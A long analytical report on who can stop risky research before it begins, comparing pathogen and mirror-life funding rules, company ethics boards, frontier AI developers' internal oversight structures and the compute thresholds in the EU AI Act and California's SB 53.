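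Much depends on the second part of the definition. A footnote adds that reviewers should weigh possible medical benefits. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who favours stricter controls, as saying that the policy's implementation could "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The American Society for Microbiology warned that the bans would weaken the country's response to outbreaks.

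The new policy does more to address missed referrals. Scientists must state in writing whether their research falls under the definition, and the independent body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. If an answer is false, the institution can lose its funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. A scientist whose project unexpectedly meets the definition must stop work at once and report it within 24 hours. These rules would all transfer well to AI training, where the developer's own staff are likely to be the first to know that a plan has changed.

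Officials planned to implement the policy in mid-November, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Suspended research must wait until agencies have issued guidance and set up the review process. Researchers can do nothing to meet that condition, however safe their work is, because it depends entirely on the government.

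### Mirror bacteria

Nobody has yet made a mirror bacterium. Many of the molecules of life could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things generally use only one. A mirror bacterium would be built from the reversed forms. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to stop it.

In December 2024, researchers from several fields published a 299-page report on the dangers of mirror life. They asked funders to commit to not supporting it and scientists to pause work on it, according to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025). No agency had appointed them to judge a proposal. Several had hoped to create mirror bacteria one day, according to the J. Craig Venter Institute (JCVI), a genomics institute. Their change of mind is some evidence that the concern is serious.

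JCVI gives its reasons in *Risks of mirror bacteria*. It can think of no beneficial use for the organisms and no containment method that would offset the risk. Work can restart only if there is compelling evidence to the contrary, so the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to build mirror bacteria. This strict rule is easier to accept because society would apparently give up little. But frontier AI models have obvious uses, so a reviewer who applied the same rule to them would have to justify the lost benefits.

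Funders have largely supported efforts to prevent the creation of mirror life. Several in the United States have said they will not fund attempts to create it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The July 2026 policy banned federal funding for such work by listing the creation of mirror organisms as an example of dangerous research. The policy is not a general prohibition, and Huxiu reported that no government had yet banned such research by law.

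The harder question now is how early in the work toward a mirror organism funders should refuse funding. JCVI wants research on mirror proteins and nucleic acids to continue, because they may be useful as medicines and do not directly enable anyone to make mirror bacteria. But the World Health Organization (WHO 2026) warns that mirror genomes and complete sets of mirror proteins could be key precursors. A National Academies workshop, which published its proceedings in 2026, also considered how to govern the technical milestones along the way. Funders who refuse too early lose useful chemistry, but if they wait until someone proposes a living mirror cell, most of the difficult work may already be done.

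### Stanford's review of AI grants

AI researchers at Stanford cannot receive grants from participating programmes until they complete the university's Ethics and Society Review, whether or not their projects involve human subjects. Bernstein, Levi, Magnus and colleagues, who designed the review, described its first year in a 2021 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

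Applicants write a statement describing the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the wider world, and how they will reduce those risks. Faculty members from different disciplines read the statement and, if they are not satisfied, ask the researchers to reconsider. The exchange continues until the reviewers are ready to recommend the project.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year. It let most of the smaller ones through on the first reading and sent back roughly three in ten. Its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, failure to involve the people affected by the work, misuse, and unrepresentative data. In a survey, 58% of the researchers who replied felt the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to use it again. The sample was small, so the margin of error puts the 58% figure between 37% and 77%, and the researchers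 were judging their own behaviour.

Still, the review shows that a panel can consider harm to society without stalling a grant programme, which answers a practical objection to giving training reviews the broader scope they need. The scheme's popularity is harder to interpret, because researchers may like it for improving their work or because they only have to write a few paragraphs to get the money. And because the review tries to improve proposals, it provides little evidence of whether its members would refuse one that rewriting could not make safe.

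### Other funders, other countries

Refusing to fund a project achieves less if someone else will pay for it, and geoengineering offers some evidence of this. After SPICE ended in Britain, Harvard's researchers took up the idea of a stratospheric experiment. Both teams had submitted to committee review, but neither had run its experiment by 2022. That year the founder of an American start-up, Make Sunsets, released balloons carrying a little sulphur dioxide in Mexico without any outside review.

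But moving was slow and difficult. SCoPEx had planned to fly over the south-western United States, then turned to Sweden, where it met many of the same objections. The start-up's balloons also did not replace the Harvard experiment, which would have measured how its particles behaved. A funder's refusal can therefore delay a line of research by years even when it cannot end it.

How much of the work continues despite a funding ban probably depends on how many others can do it. Mirror life needs rare skills, and experts put it 10 to 30 years away, according to BBC Science Focus. But the European Union, the United States and China have all funded projects in the area, some as recently as 2019. An American ban alone would leave the European Union and China free to resume. The July policy bars American funding for life-science research in countries of concern, but those countries can still fund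 their own.

Privately funded research is a more serious gap. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) described the limitation to federal funding as a weakness of the earlier pathogen rules, and the government acknowledges that it needs new legislation to stop all such research. As a partial remedy, it requires any institution that takes federal money for life sciences to look for potentially dangerous research in all its laboratories, including privately funded work, and report it every year. Universities with hundreds of federal grants have good reason to comply, but the government only encourages companies without federal grants to do so, and warns that ignoring this may affect their eligibility for federal funding in the future.

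### Who could do this for a frontier developer

Frontier developers are mostly in that company's position. But they need enormous sums of money and many chips, which gives investors, cloud providers and parent companies some of a funder's power.

Investors usually buy a share of a company rather than pay for a particular training run, so once they have invested, they cannot easily withhold money from one project. They could agree in advance to pay in instalments, with an independent review before each large run, but they would be asking the company to delay the product they hope to profit from. An investor who insisted on these terms might also lose the deal to a less demanding one.

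A cloud provider is better placed to stop a training run because it supplies the computing power. It could rent out enough chips for trial runs and hold back the rest until the developer produced a signed approval. It could also tell from its own usage records whether a run had grown beyond the plan. The Swedish Space Corporation had this kind of power over SCoPEx and could use it without understanding atmospheric chemistry better than Harvard did. However, cloud providers earn money from every hour of training, and some of the largest have invested in the developers they serve, as Amazon and Google have in Anthropic. A developer with several suppliers, or its own data centres, could also take the work elsewhere.

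The parent company is the closest equivalent to a research council. Alphabet, for example, can set Google DeepMind's budget, ask for results at each stage and refuse to pay for the next. DeepMind can't simply look for another owner. But Alphabet would be deciding whether to delay its own product, whereas the EPSRC had no product to sell.

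## Choosing who decides: company committees and boards

Any company that reviews its own projects has the same conflict of interest as Alphabet, and companies have tried four ways of managing it. They have asked outsiders for advice, set up committees of their own managers, made one officer responsible for safety, and given the final decision to a board of directors or a trust.

| Design | Who appoints the reviewers | What they see | Can they block a project? | Who can dismiss them |
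|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory board of outsiders | The company's managers | What managers choose to show them | No | The company's managers |
| Internal review committee | Senior managers | Proposals that staff refer to it, often in detail | Usually, unless someone more senior overrules it | Senior managers |
| Safety officer | Usually the chief executive | Nearly everything | Only if the work needs the officer's approval | Usually the chief executive |
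| Board of directors or trust | Shareholders, a parent nonprofit or existing trustees | Mostly what managers report | A board can. A trust may have to act through the board | Whoever holds the votes |

Employees can see a project early and in detail, but they work for the people who want it built. Directors are harder to remove, but they learn about the project mainly from those people.

### Advice from outsiders

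Axon makes Taser stun guns and most of the body cameras that American police wear. In 2018 it set up an ethics board of outsiders, including academics, police officers and civil liberties advocates. The board's first report, in June 2019, advised against putting face recognition on the cameras because the technology was not reliable enough and worked less well for some groups than for others. Axon agreed not to sell the feature for the time being, though it kept the option of further research. The board had no power to impose this early stop, which came before the product existed.

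Axon gave the board's advice much less weight three years later. After more than a year of discussing a drone armed with a Taser, the board voted eight to four against even a small pilot in which police would use the drone only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. A few weeks later, on 24 May 2022, a gunman killed nineteen children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, responded by announcing a plan to put Taser drones in schools, although board members had pleaded with the company to hold back. Within days Smith paused the project, and nine of the board's twelve members resigned.

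Axon followed the board's advice when managers were willing to accept it and ignored it when the chief executive strongly disagreed. The public row over the drone, including the resignations, seems to have halted the project after the board's vote failed to. But advisers can resign only once, and afterwards the company has fewer internal critics. The 2019 decision on face recognition didn't last. In December 2025, three years after most of the original board had left, the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon cameras that looked for the faces of about 7,000 people on a watch list.

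On 26 March 2019, Google named eight people to an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which planned to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one of them, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. One member withdrew, and on 4 April Google dissolved the council before it had given any advice.

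Google had chosen every member itself, so it had to answer for every choice, and closing the council was easier than defending it. Fixed terms and appointments by an outside body would have made the council harder to abolish. The drawback is that they would also have kept in place a member whom many employees found unacceptable. But a council that can survive only while everybody likes its members won't be much use for refusing a popular project.

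### Committees of managers

Internal committees have a better record of saying no. *Money, mimicry and mind control* (Reuters, 2021) describes decisions at Google, Microsoft and IBM, based on interviews with the people in charge of AI ethics there.

In 2020 a financial firm wanted Google's cloud business to help it build an AI system for deciding whom to lend money to. A committee of about twenty managers, social scientists and engineers voted unanimously against the deal. The system would have learned from past lending, and the committee feared it would repeat past discrimination by race and sex. The committee had already turned down three similar proposals, so it ruled out all deals on creditworthiness until somebody solved the problem. A more senior Google committee of more than a dozen top executives and engineers held back new features for reading emotions from faces, because people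 in different cultures show their feelings differently.

Early in the pandemic, a client asked IBM for face recognition that could spot fevers and missing masks. IBM's board of about twenty department heads rejected the request, concluding that people could do the checks with less intrusion on privacy. Microsoft's reviewers considered software that imitates a person's voice, which could give speech back to people who had lost it but could also produce convincing fakes. They allowed it only for approved customers and required proof that the speaker had consented.

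The people who described these cases had helped run the committees and had good reason to pick examples that reflected well on them. Reuters' account includes no refusal rate and can't show how often a committee gave way. Still, the decisions were specific and cost the companies business, which is more than most ethics boards can point to. Google's rule on credit was particularly sensible. Once a committee has refused the same kind of proposal four times, a general rule avoids repeating the argument and lets sales staff know what not to promise.

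None of these committees had to turn down anything its company depended on. Losing a lending contract would barely affect Google. A frontier developer's revenue forecasts, chip contracts and share price all depend on its next model, and a committee of managers would have to tell its own bosses to delay it. The 2021 cases make it plausible that insiders will refuse a bad deal, but they are weak evidence that the same people would halt a large training run.

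### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

Anthropic divides the decision among more people than most developers do. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff experts write a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is good enough and on any resulting plans for development or deployment. Afterwards, they send their decision and the report to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses most of the directors.

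The board and the Trust have to approve a decision to go ahead only when "marginal risk" plays a major role in it. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the dangers that other companies' models pose anyway. The trigger is well chosen, because a company can use that argument to excuse almost anything. But the policy does not specify who judges whether the argument plays a major role. In practice, the chief executive and the officer may well make that judgement, since they give the report its final review and decide whether to go ahead.

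Apart from the chief executive, the officer is the only person with a regular say over training. The officer's duties include approving relevant decisions on development as well as deployment. If that approval is required, withholding it amounts to a veto. But the policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the two, and no rule on who appoints or dismisses the officer. If the chief executive can replace the officer, the veto has little force.

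In October 2024 the post passed from one Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, to another, Jared Kaplan. A co-founder is much harder to push aside than an ordinary employee, but also has more to lose if the company falls behind, and may have spent years agreeing with the chief executive about what to build.

The timing of the Risk Reports is another weakness for anyone who wants to stop a project early. The reports cover models in public use and some that staff use internally. A new pretraining run does not by itself require a report, so one could begin between two reports without a required review. The officer can still intervene, but nobody has to ask the board's permission before training starts.

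The Trust's power is large but indirect. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for its planned stock-market flotation, the trustees have no financial interest in the company. They can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors through a special class of share. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that they have no authority over strategy or daily management. To stop a training run, the trustees would have to persuade the directors to act or replace them with people who would, which could take longer than the run itself.

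Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for the choice of reviewers. Anthropic asks those reviewers to publish their comments within thirty days. The Trust could use this power without removing anyone, and a critical review would make it harder for directors to do nothing.

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) uses the company's charter to work out who elected each director. Ordinary shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Investors with preferred shares had elected a third director. The Trust was entitled to four seats, a majority of the board, but had filled only three after one of its directors resigned in May. In early October, the board was therefore split evenly between the Trust's directors and the shareholders' directors,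 and the chief executive broke ties. If the Trust's directors had all voted to stop a project and the other three had voted against stopping it, Dario Amodei could have decided the matter, barring a conflict of interest. The Trust could have had its majority by filling the empty seat.

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee that helps oversee the models. Its members in October were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Both hold seats that the Trust fills. Drug companies have long had to wait for regulators' approval, and Narasimhan's background in that industry may be useful. But neither member is an AI researcher, so on a technical question they would have to rely on Anthropic's staff or hire an outside expert.

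After Anthropic's public offering, a company owned by its seven co-founders would hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors the Trust does not choose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust. Under the original design, a large enough majority of shareholders could also change the Trust's rules without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes this as a "failsafe" for shareholders.

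Outside investors would have little power to enforce the Trust's terms. According to Sharma (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, an investor or group can go to court to enforce them only after holding at least 10% of a defined set of voting shares for a year, and must keep those shares throughout the case. That is hard to do in a company with an expected value of $1.5 trillion. The trustees, the founders' company and Anthropic itself can also enforce the terms.

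All this protects a cautious chief executive from impatient investors much better than it protects the public from an incautious one. Protection from investors is valuable, and Amodei may be relying on it for the delay Anthropic has announced. But Amodei announced that delay himself, so it is not evidence that anyone else at the company could impose one.

### OpenAI's advisers and its safety committee

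Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff from several departments recommends what safeguards a model needs. Its advice can concern training as well as release, because the Critical threshold also applies during development. The group cannot stop either one itself. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the result.

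OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has become more independent since it began in May 2024. Its first members included Sam Altman, the company's chief executive (Fortune, 2024), and several of its safety and research managers. Altman was therefore helping to oversee decisions for which he was responsible. That September, OpenAI made it a committee of directors that excluded Altman and was led by Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Peters reports in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board* that the new committee had the authority to delay a model's launch over safety concerns.

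The committee now belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the attorney general of Delaware announced that the committee would be able to require safety measures, including halting a release, even where OpenAI's own thresholds would allow the release. This is a strong power because the committee doesn't have to show that anyone has broken a rule. It might extend to pausing training, but halting a release is the most drastic step the announcement named.

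Other documents also focus on deployment more than development. Managers brief the committee on safety tests for major releases, when training is largely over. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, the company will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI may approve further development and internal use as well as deployment. That implies that development also requires acceptable risk, but the framework explicitly prohibits only deployment when the risk is too high.

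The full board has wider authority. The governance appendix of the April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the board to reverse a decision by the company's leaders and order a different course. The board could use this power to stop a training run, but the directors would first have to know about the run and understand why it was dangerous.

The committee gained someone well able to judge that in September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and has since evaluated frontier models for the US government. He also attends meetings of the company's own board, without a vote. A drawback of the appointment is that Christiano, who still advises the government, now stays out of all its model evaluations, including those of other companies' models.

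Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how this chain worked in August. Axios reported that the Preparedness Framework required the slowdown in Astra's development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the pause and the restart of the large RL run on 28 August, but it does not identify the person or committee that decided on either. The Safety and Security Committee may have insisted on the pause, or Altman may have ordered it and told the committee later. Outsiders would need to know which happened to judge whether the committee can stop training.

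### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind relies on councils of senior staff. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework named three that might review and approve the company's response when a model approached a dangerous level of ability. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, led the AGI Safety Council. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Two DeepMind executives chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, and the third council belonged to Google as a whole.

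These people know the models well, and a model past a threshold needed their approval before general release. But a council that starts work when a model nears a threshold is judging a model that already exists. The framework also had no procedure for overruling Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, about a training run. The people who clearly can overrule him are at Google, which owns DeepMind and pays for its chips.

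DeepMind's founders once hoped for more independence. When they sold the company to Google in 2014, Google promised them an ethics board, but it never made the members public. They later spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. An independent DeepMind might have been more willing to stop a project, or it might simply have been less answerable to anyone. The decision to stop a project now rests inside Google, an ordinary company whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control just over half of the shareholder votes.

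| Developer | Who besides the chief executive can stop a release | Who besides the chief executive can stop a training run |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Safety and Security Committee, or the full board | The full board. The committee's power here is unclear |
| Anthropic | The Responsible Scaling Officer, if approval is truly required, or the board. The Trust in marginal-risk cases | The same people, but a new run does not automatically come before the board or the Trust |
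| Google DeepMind | The councils, for models past a threshold, or Google's management | Google's management. The councils have no clear power of their own |

At all three developers, someone other than the chief executive could lawfully stop a training run, but new runs don't automatically require the consent of anyone independent of management. To stop a run, the directors would have to learn of it, decide to intervene and, if the chief executive resisted, be ready to replace him.

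### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Their legal position was about as strong as a board's can be, because the nonprofit controlled the company, investors had no vote on the board, and Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion, had no seat.

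Within three days Microsoft had offered Altman a job. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter calling on the board to resign and threatening to follow him there. Many also had money at stake, because they had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. By 22 November Altman had an agreement to return. Three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

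OpenAI's board had the right to dismiss Altman but could not make the staff work for anyone else, and a developer has little besides leases and chip contracts without its researchers. Investors didn't need a vote to influence the outcome either, because Microsoft could offer the staff jobs.

How far this applies to stopping a project is less clear. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the affair for OpenAI, found that the directors had acted within their powers but that the dismissal arose from a breakdown of trust, not from worries about product safety or the pace of development. The directors also explained very little, even to their own staff. A board that delayed one training run for a stated reason would be asking for much less, and some researchers might well agree with it. The episode shows that staff and investors can defeat a board that surprises them, but nobody has yet tried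 making a smaller demand and explaining it well.

The directors had also been poorly informed. One of the four, Helen Toner, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. A board that isn't told about a product launch is unlikely to hear about a training run in time to prevent it.

Researchers who could bring back a dismissed chief executive could presumably also refuse to start a run that their own safety officer had rejected. They would be more likely to refuse if they knew about the rejection and if refusing didn't cost them a year's pay. At least 200 Anthropic employees receive each Risk Report without redactions, and staff can report suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously, to someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer if they prefer.

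### Making a stop affordable

Sharma argues that a safety decision can withstand commercial pressure only if the company has somebody with the authority to pause, the money to sustain the pause, and consequences for any manager who ignores it. The money is the most neglected of these. Sharma wants the finance chief to work out how a ninety-day delay would affect computing bills, customer contracts, cash and pay before the board approves a launch.

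The same exercise would be more useful before a pretraining run, when a company can still arrange its contracts to make waiting cheaper. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, but a developer that delays a run can still use its chips to serve customers or run safety experiments. Anthropic also has about $131 billion in hand by the same account, so it could survive a delay of a few months. The greater danger is that managers and investors will treat a missed forecast as a failure. A board could reduce that danger by warning investors that it may delay training and by promising staff that a safety stop won't affect their bonuses.

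Sharma would also require anyone who overrides a decision to put their name and reasons on record before the work goes ahead. For a training run, that record should go to the directors while they still have time to object.

A rule borrowed from banking could make the safety officer's position more secure. American regulations require the chief risk officer of a large bank to report both to the chief executive and to the board's risk committee. An AI developer could go further and let only its board's risk committee dismiss the safety officer. The officer would still have to get along with colleagues who wanted to launch, but would no longer depend on them for the job.

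Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, suggest that Anthropic could require board approval before deploying any model above a certain level of ability, and that this would be a relatively small burden. To stop a project before training, the board would have to vote before pretraining. The company would have to base the threshold on the planned size of the run, because there would be no model to test. Directors would then know about every large run in advance, and a chief executive who wanted to go ahead would need to win a vote. At present, directors who want to stop a run have to find out about it and organise a vote themselves.

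## Setting triggers for review and grounds for refusal

Williams and Freund's idea would require directors to vote before pretraining, so something has to bring the project to them while it is still a plan. A *trigger* is a fact about a project that sends it to a review body, and a *ground* is a reason the body may give for refusing it. A trigger can be crude, because a harmless project that gets caught loses a few weeks at most. A ground needs more care, because a vague one may let members block whatever they dislike or leave them with nothing firm enough to block anything.

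### Counting operations

Computing power is the easiest trigger to apply early, because a developer has to plan and pay for it in advance. A common rule of thumb for language models is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that make up the model's weights. For each token the model processes, each parameter takes part in about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameter then takes about four more. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so the formula counts only these *active* parameters.

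Training a model with 10¹² (a trillion) active parameters on 3 × 10¹³ (30 trillion) tokens would take 6 × 10¹² × 3 × 10¹³ = 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations. That is 18 times the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ and 1.8 times the threshold of 10²⁶ in California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53).

Suppose the developer has 100,000 chips, each doing 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The run would take about six weeks, passing the European threshold on the third day and the Californian one after 23 days. If a review began only once the chips had reached a threshold, partly trained weights would already exist, so an early review has to be triggered by the planned total.

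Any fixed threshold also goes out of date, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Anthropic's policy gives an example in which efficiency triples every year. At that rate, a developer could match the example model a year later with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below California's threshold. In the third year, the number of operations needed would fall below the European threshold too.

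Some developers have used relative triggers instead. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Naver planned to test its systems every three months, or sooner if performance had risen sixfold, with computing power as one indicator. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that also counts better algorithms. After the example model, the next assessment would be due at the equivalent of 7.2 × 10²⁶ operations. A relative trigger adjusts as models improve, but it would be hard to write into law because each company would face a different threshold.

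### What the law requires before training

Neither law makes a developer ask permission to train a model. Most of their specific paperwork comes later.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of general-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties for those with yearly revenue over $500 million |
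| Before training | Notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| During training | Assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft, report serious incidents | Keep following the framework, report critical safety incidents, and send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use |
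| At release | Supply technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data | Publish a report on the model, including its risk assessments |

Under the EU AI Act, a developer may have to notify the Commission before pretraining begins, since it knows the size of a run when it reserves the chips, but it does not have to wait for a reply. The Commission's 2025 guidance applies the risk duties from the start of the main pretraining run. However, the Act exempts research and development on models that have not reached the market, so the extent of those duties is open to dispute. The Commission can demand safeguards and restrict a model's sale, but the Act does not expressly empower it to forbid a training run.

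The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply, is stricter on paper. Under Measure 4.2, signatories "will only proceed with the development" of a model if they find its systemic risks acceptable. They must also act if they can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable. This comes close to a go/no-go decision, except that the company decides what is acceptable. Measure 4.1 limits that freedom a little by requiring the company to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

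SB 53 requires large developers to review their assessments and safeguards when they decide whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally", but not when they decide whether to train one. SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers, before training a model, to have a written safety protocol, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

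SB 53 might still affect training indirectly. If a large developer's published framework includes a promise to halt development, California can seek a penalty for breaking it. But that gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise against making the promise. OpenAI's promise to halt appears in its Preparedness Framework, but the company publishes a separate Frontier Governance Framework for legal purposes, so it is unclear whether the state could enforce the promise.

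### How projects escape

The simplest way to avoid a threshold is to split the work. A developer could stop the example run at 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations, then start a "new" project from the saved weights and use the same amount again. Neither run would reach California's threshold on its own. SB 53 addresses this by adding the compute used for later fine-tuning, RL and other major changes to the total.

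Splitting the work between companies is harder to prevent. Under the Commission's guidance, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the original developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original computing power. For the example model, a third is 6 × 10²⁵ operations. Another company could therefore improve the model using almost six times the European threshold without taking on those duties. A developer can also have a large model write training material for a smaller one, which then learns much of what the large one knows with a fraction of the computing power. The preamble to the EU Act counts the computing used to make such data, but SB 53's definition does not mention it.

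Relabelling takes even less effort. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework mainly covers deployments, including some internal ones, so a team that calls its model a research project may face less scrutiny. OpenAI can still choose a point during development to review such a project if its forecasts suggest severe risk, but this depends on somebody making the forecast. OpenAI says its August pause in RL training applied to its latest models "intended for deployment", although it also suspended some research work that could run code or reach the internet. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that a developer's plans for a model are a poor guide to what the model might do before those plans are carried out.

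A developer can also move the dangerous part of the work to a later stage, such as RL. The 6 × parameters × tokens formula estimates pretraining compute well, but it omits the computing a model uses in RL to generate the attempts it learns from. The amount of computing also doesn't measure what an RL run teaches, and a short run on hacking could be more worrying than a long one on grammar. OpenAI noted in 2025 that advances in reasoning could produce new abilities with less training than before.

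A review body could close most of these gaps by counting all the planned computing behind a model, whoever pays for it and whatever they call it. The total should include earlier training of the same weights and the computing used to make synthetic data. The body would still need other triggers that do not depend on size.

### Forecasts and stages

One trigger for review is a forecast that a model will reach a dangerous level of ability. The safeguards for development in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework apply when a model reaches the Critical level and also when OpenAI expects it to.

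OpenAI's handling of Astra shows the value of acting before the evidence is complete. The company tightened its rules for working with the model on 7 August 2026, when it could not yet rule out Critical hacking ability. It announced on 1 September, after more tests, that Astra had reached that level. If the trigger had required proof, staff could have kept developing the model under weaker rules for more than three weeks.

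"Cannot rule out" is a demanding trigger for the developer because uncertainty alone sets it off. But in this case, the doubt arose from tests of an existing model. Before pretraining, a developer with nothing to test could claim that it has no particular reason for concern. A review body could therefore ask for a written forecast of dangerous abilities with every large training plan, and treat a missing or unsupported forecast as a trigger.

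Reviewing a project at set stages doesn't require a forecast. Microsoft's policy calls for an initial check of a model's abilities during pretraining, after pretraining and before deployment, then at least every six months. The Code of Practice lets developers define their checkpoints by time, computing power, stage of development or the tools and access that a model receives. Including access is useful because connecting an old model to the internet may create more danger than slightly enlarging a new one.

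OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. All training happens in the research stage, so a review between stages comes too late to stop a model from being trained.

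OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". OpenAI hopes these documents will eventually become *safety cases*, the evidence-based arguments engineers make for aircraft and nuclear plants. The same requirement could apply before pretraining.

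### Five grounds for refusal

Some projects are so objectionable that reviewers shouldn't have to weigh benefits against harms before refusing them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, forbids its member states to develop, make, keep or use chemical weapons "under any circumstances". Many poisons also have ordinary industrial uses, so the treaty allows a state to have a toxic chemical for a permitted purpose, provided the type and quantity fit that purpose.

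A prohibition of this kind leaves developers the least room to argue for an exception. In AI, it would work best for a model built for a single forbidden purpose, but a frontier model has thousands of uses. Reviewers could still borrow the treaty's test of quantity. If a developer says it is building an office assistant, but the training plan contains a million exercises in breaking into computers, that many exercises do not fit the stated purpose.

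Frontier safety policies rely more on a second ground, *capability without matching safeguards*. OpenAI's Critical threshold is the clearest example. In general, it marks abilities that create a meaningful risk of a new kind of severe harm "with no ready precedent". Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For hacking, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

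- With suitable tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

Biology and AI self-improvement also have Critical levels. A model would reach the self-improvement level if, for example, it produced a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and kept up that pace for several months. At any Critical level, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

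Reviewers can apply this ground without estimating the chance of a disaster, because they judge what the model can do and whether the protection is adequate. The word "specified" is the weak point because the instruction, read alone, would allow work to resume once OpenAI had written its standard, even if nobody had met it. That probably isn't the intention, since another part of the framework requires adequate safeguards during development, but a restart condition should not depend on reading two passages together.

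A *numerical risk limit* seems more exact. The US Federal Aviation Administration will license a commercial rocket launch only if the expected number of deaths and serious injuries among the public is no more than one per 10,000 such launches. Engineers can estimate this from records of earlier rockets, the flight path and the number of people underneath.

The best-known numerical limit for a disaster that could kill everyone has a much weaker basis. In 1942, physicists working on the atomic bomb worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who led much of the early research, reportedly decided that the project could go ahead only if the chance was below about three in a million. The figure comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton in 1959 for *The American Weekly*, a Sunday magazine. Buck wrote that the calculated risk was slightly lower.

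That was almost fourteen years after the first atomic test, and Compton had told the story differently in his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*. There he gave no number and recalled a stricter rule, that the bomb must never be built unless the scientists could firmly conclude that it would not ignite the air or the sea. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, later denied that there had been any such chance. A technical report that Edward Teller and two colleagues finished in 1946 compares the energy that burning air would release with the energy it would lose, but does not derive a probability of three in a million. Compton may well have mentioned the figure to Buck, but there is no good evidence that anyone used it as a formal limit before the test.

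It would also have been a surprisingly loose limit. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, some 70 million times the expected casualties allowed for a rocket launch. Reviewers who want to set a limit for AI should do this multiplication first. Unlike rocket engineers, they will have no record of comparable failures from which to estimate the risk.

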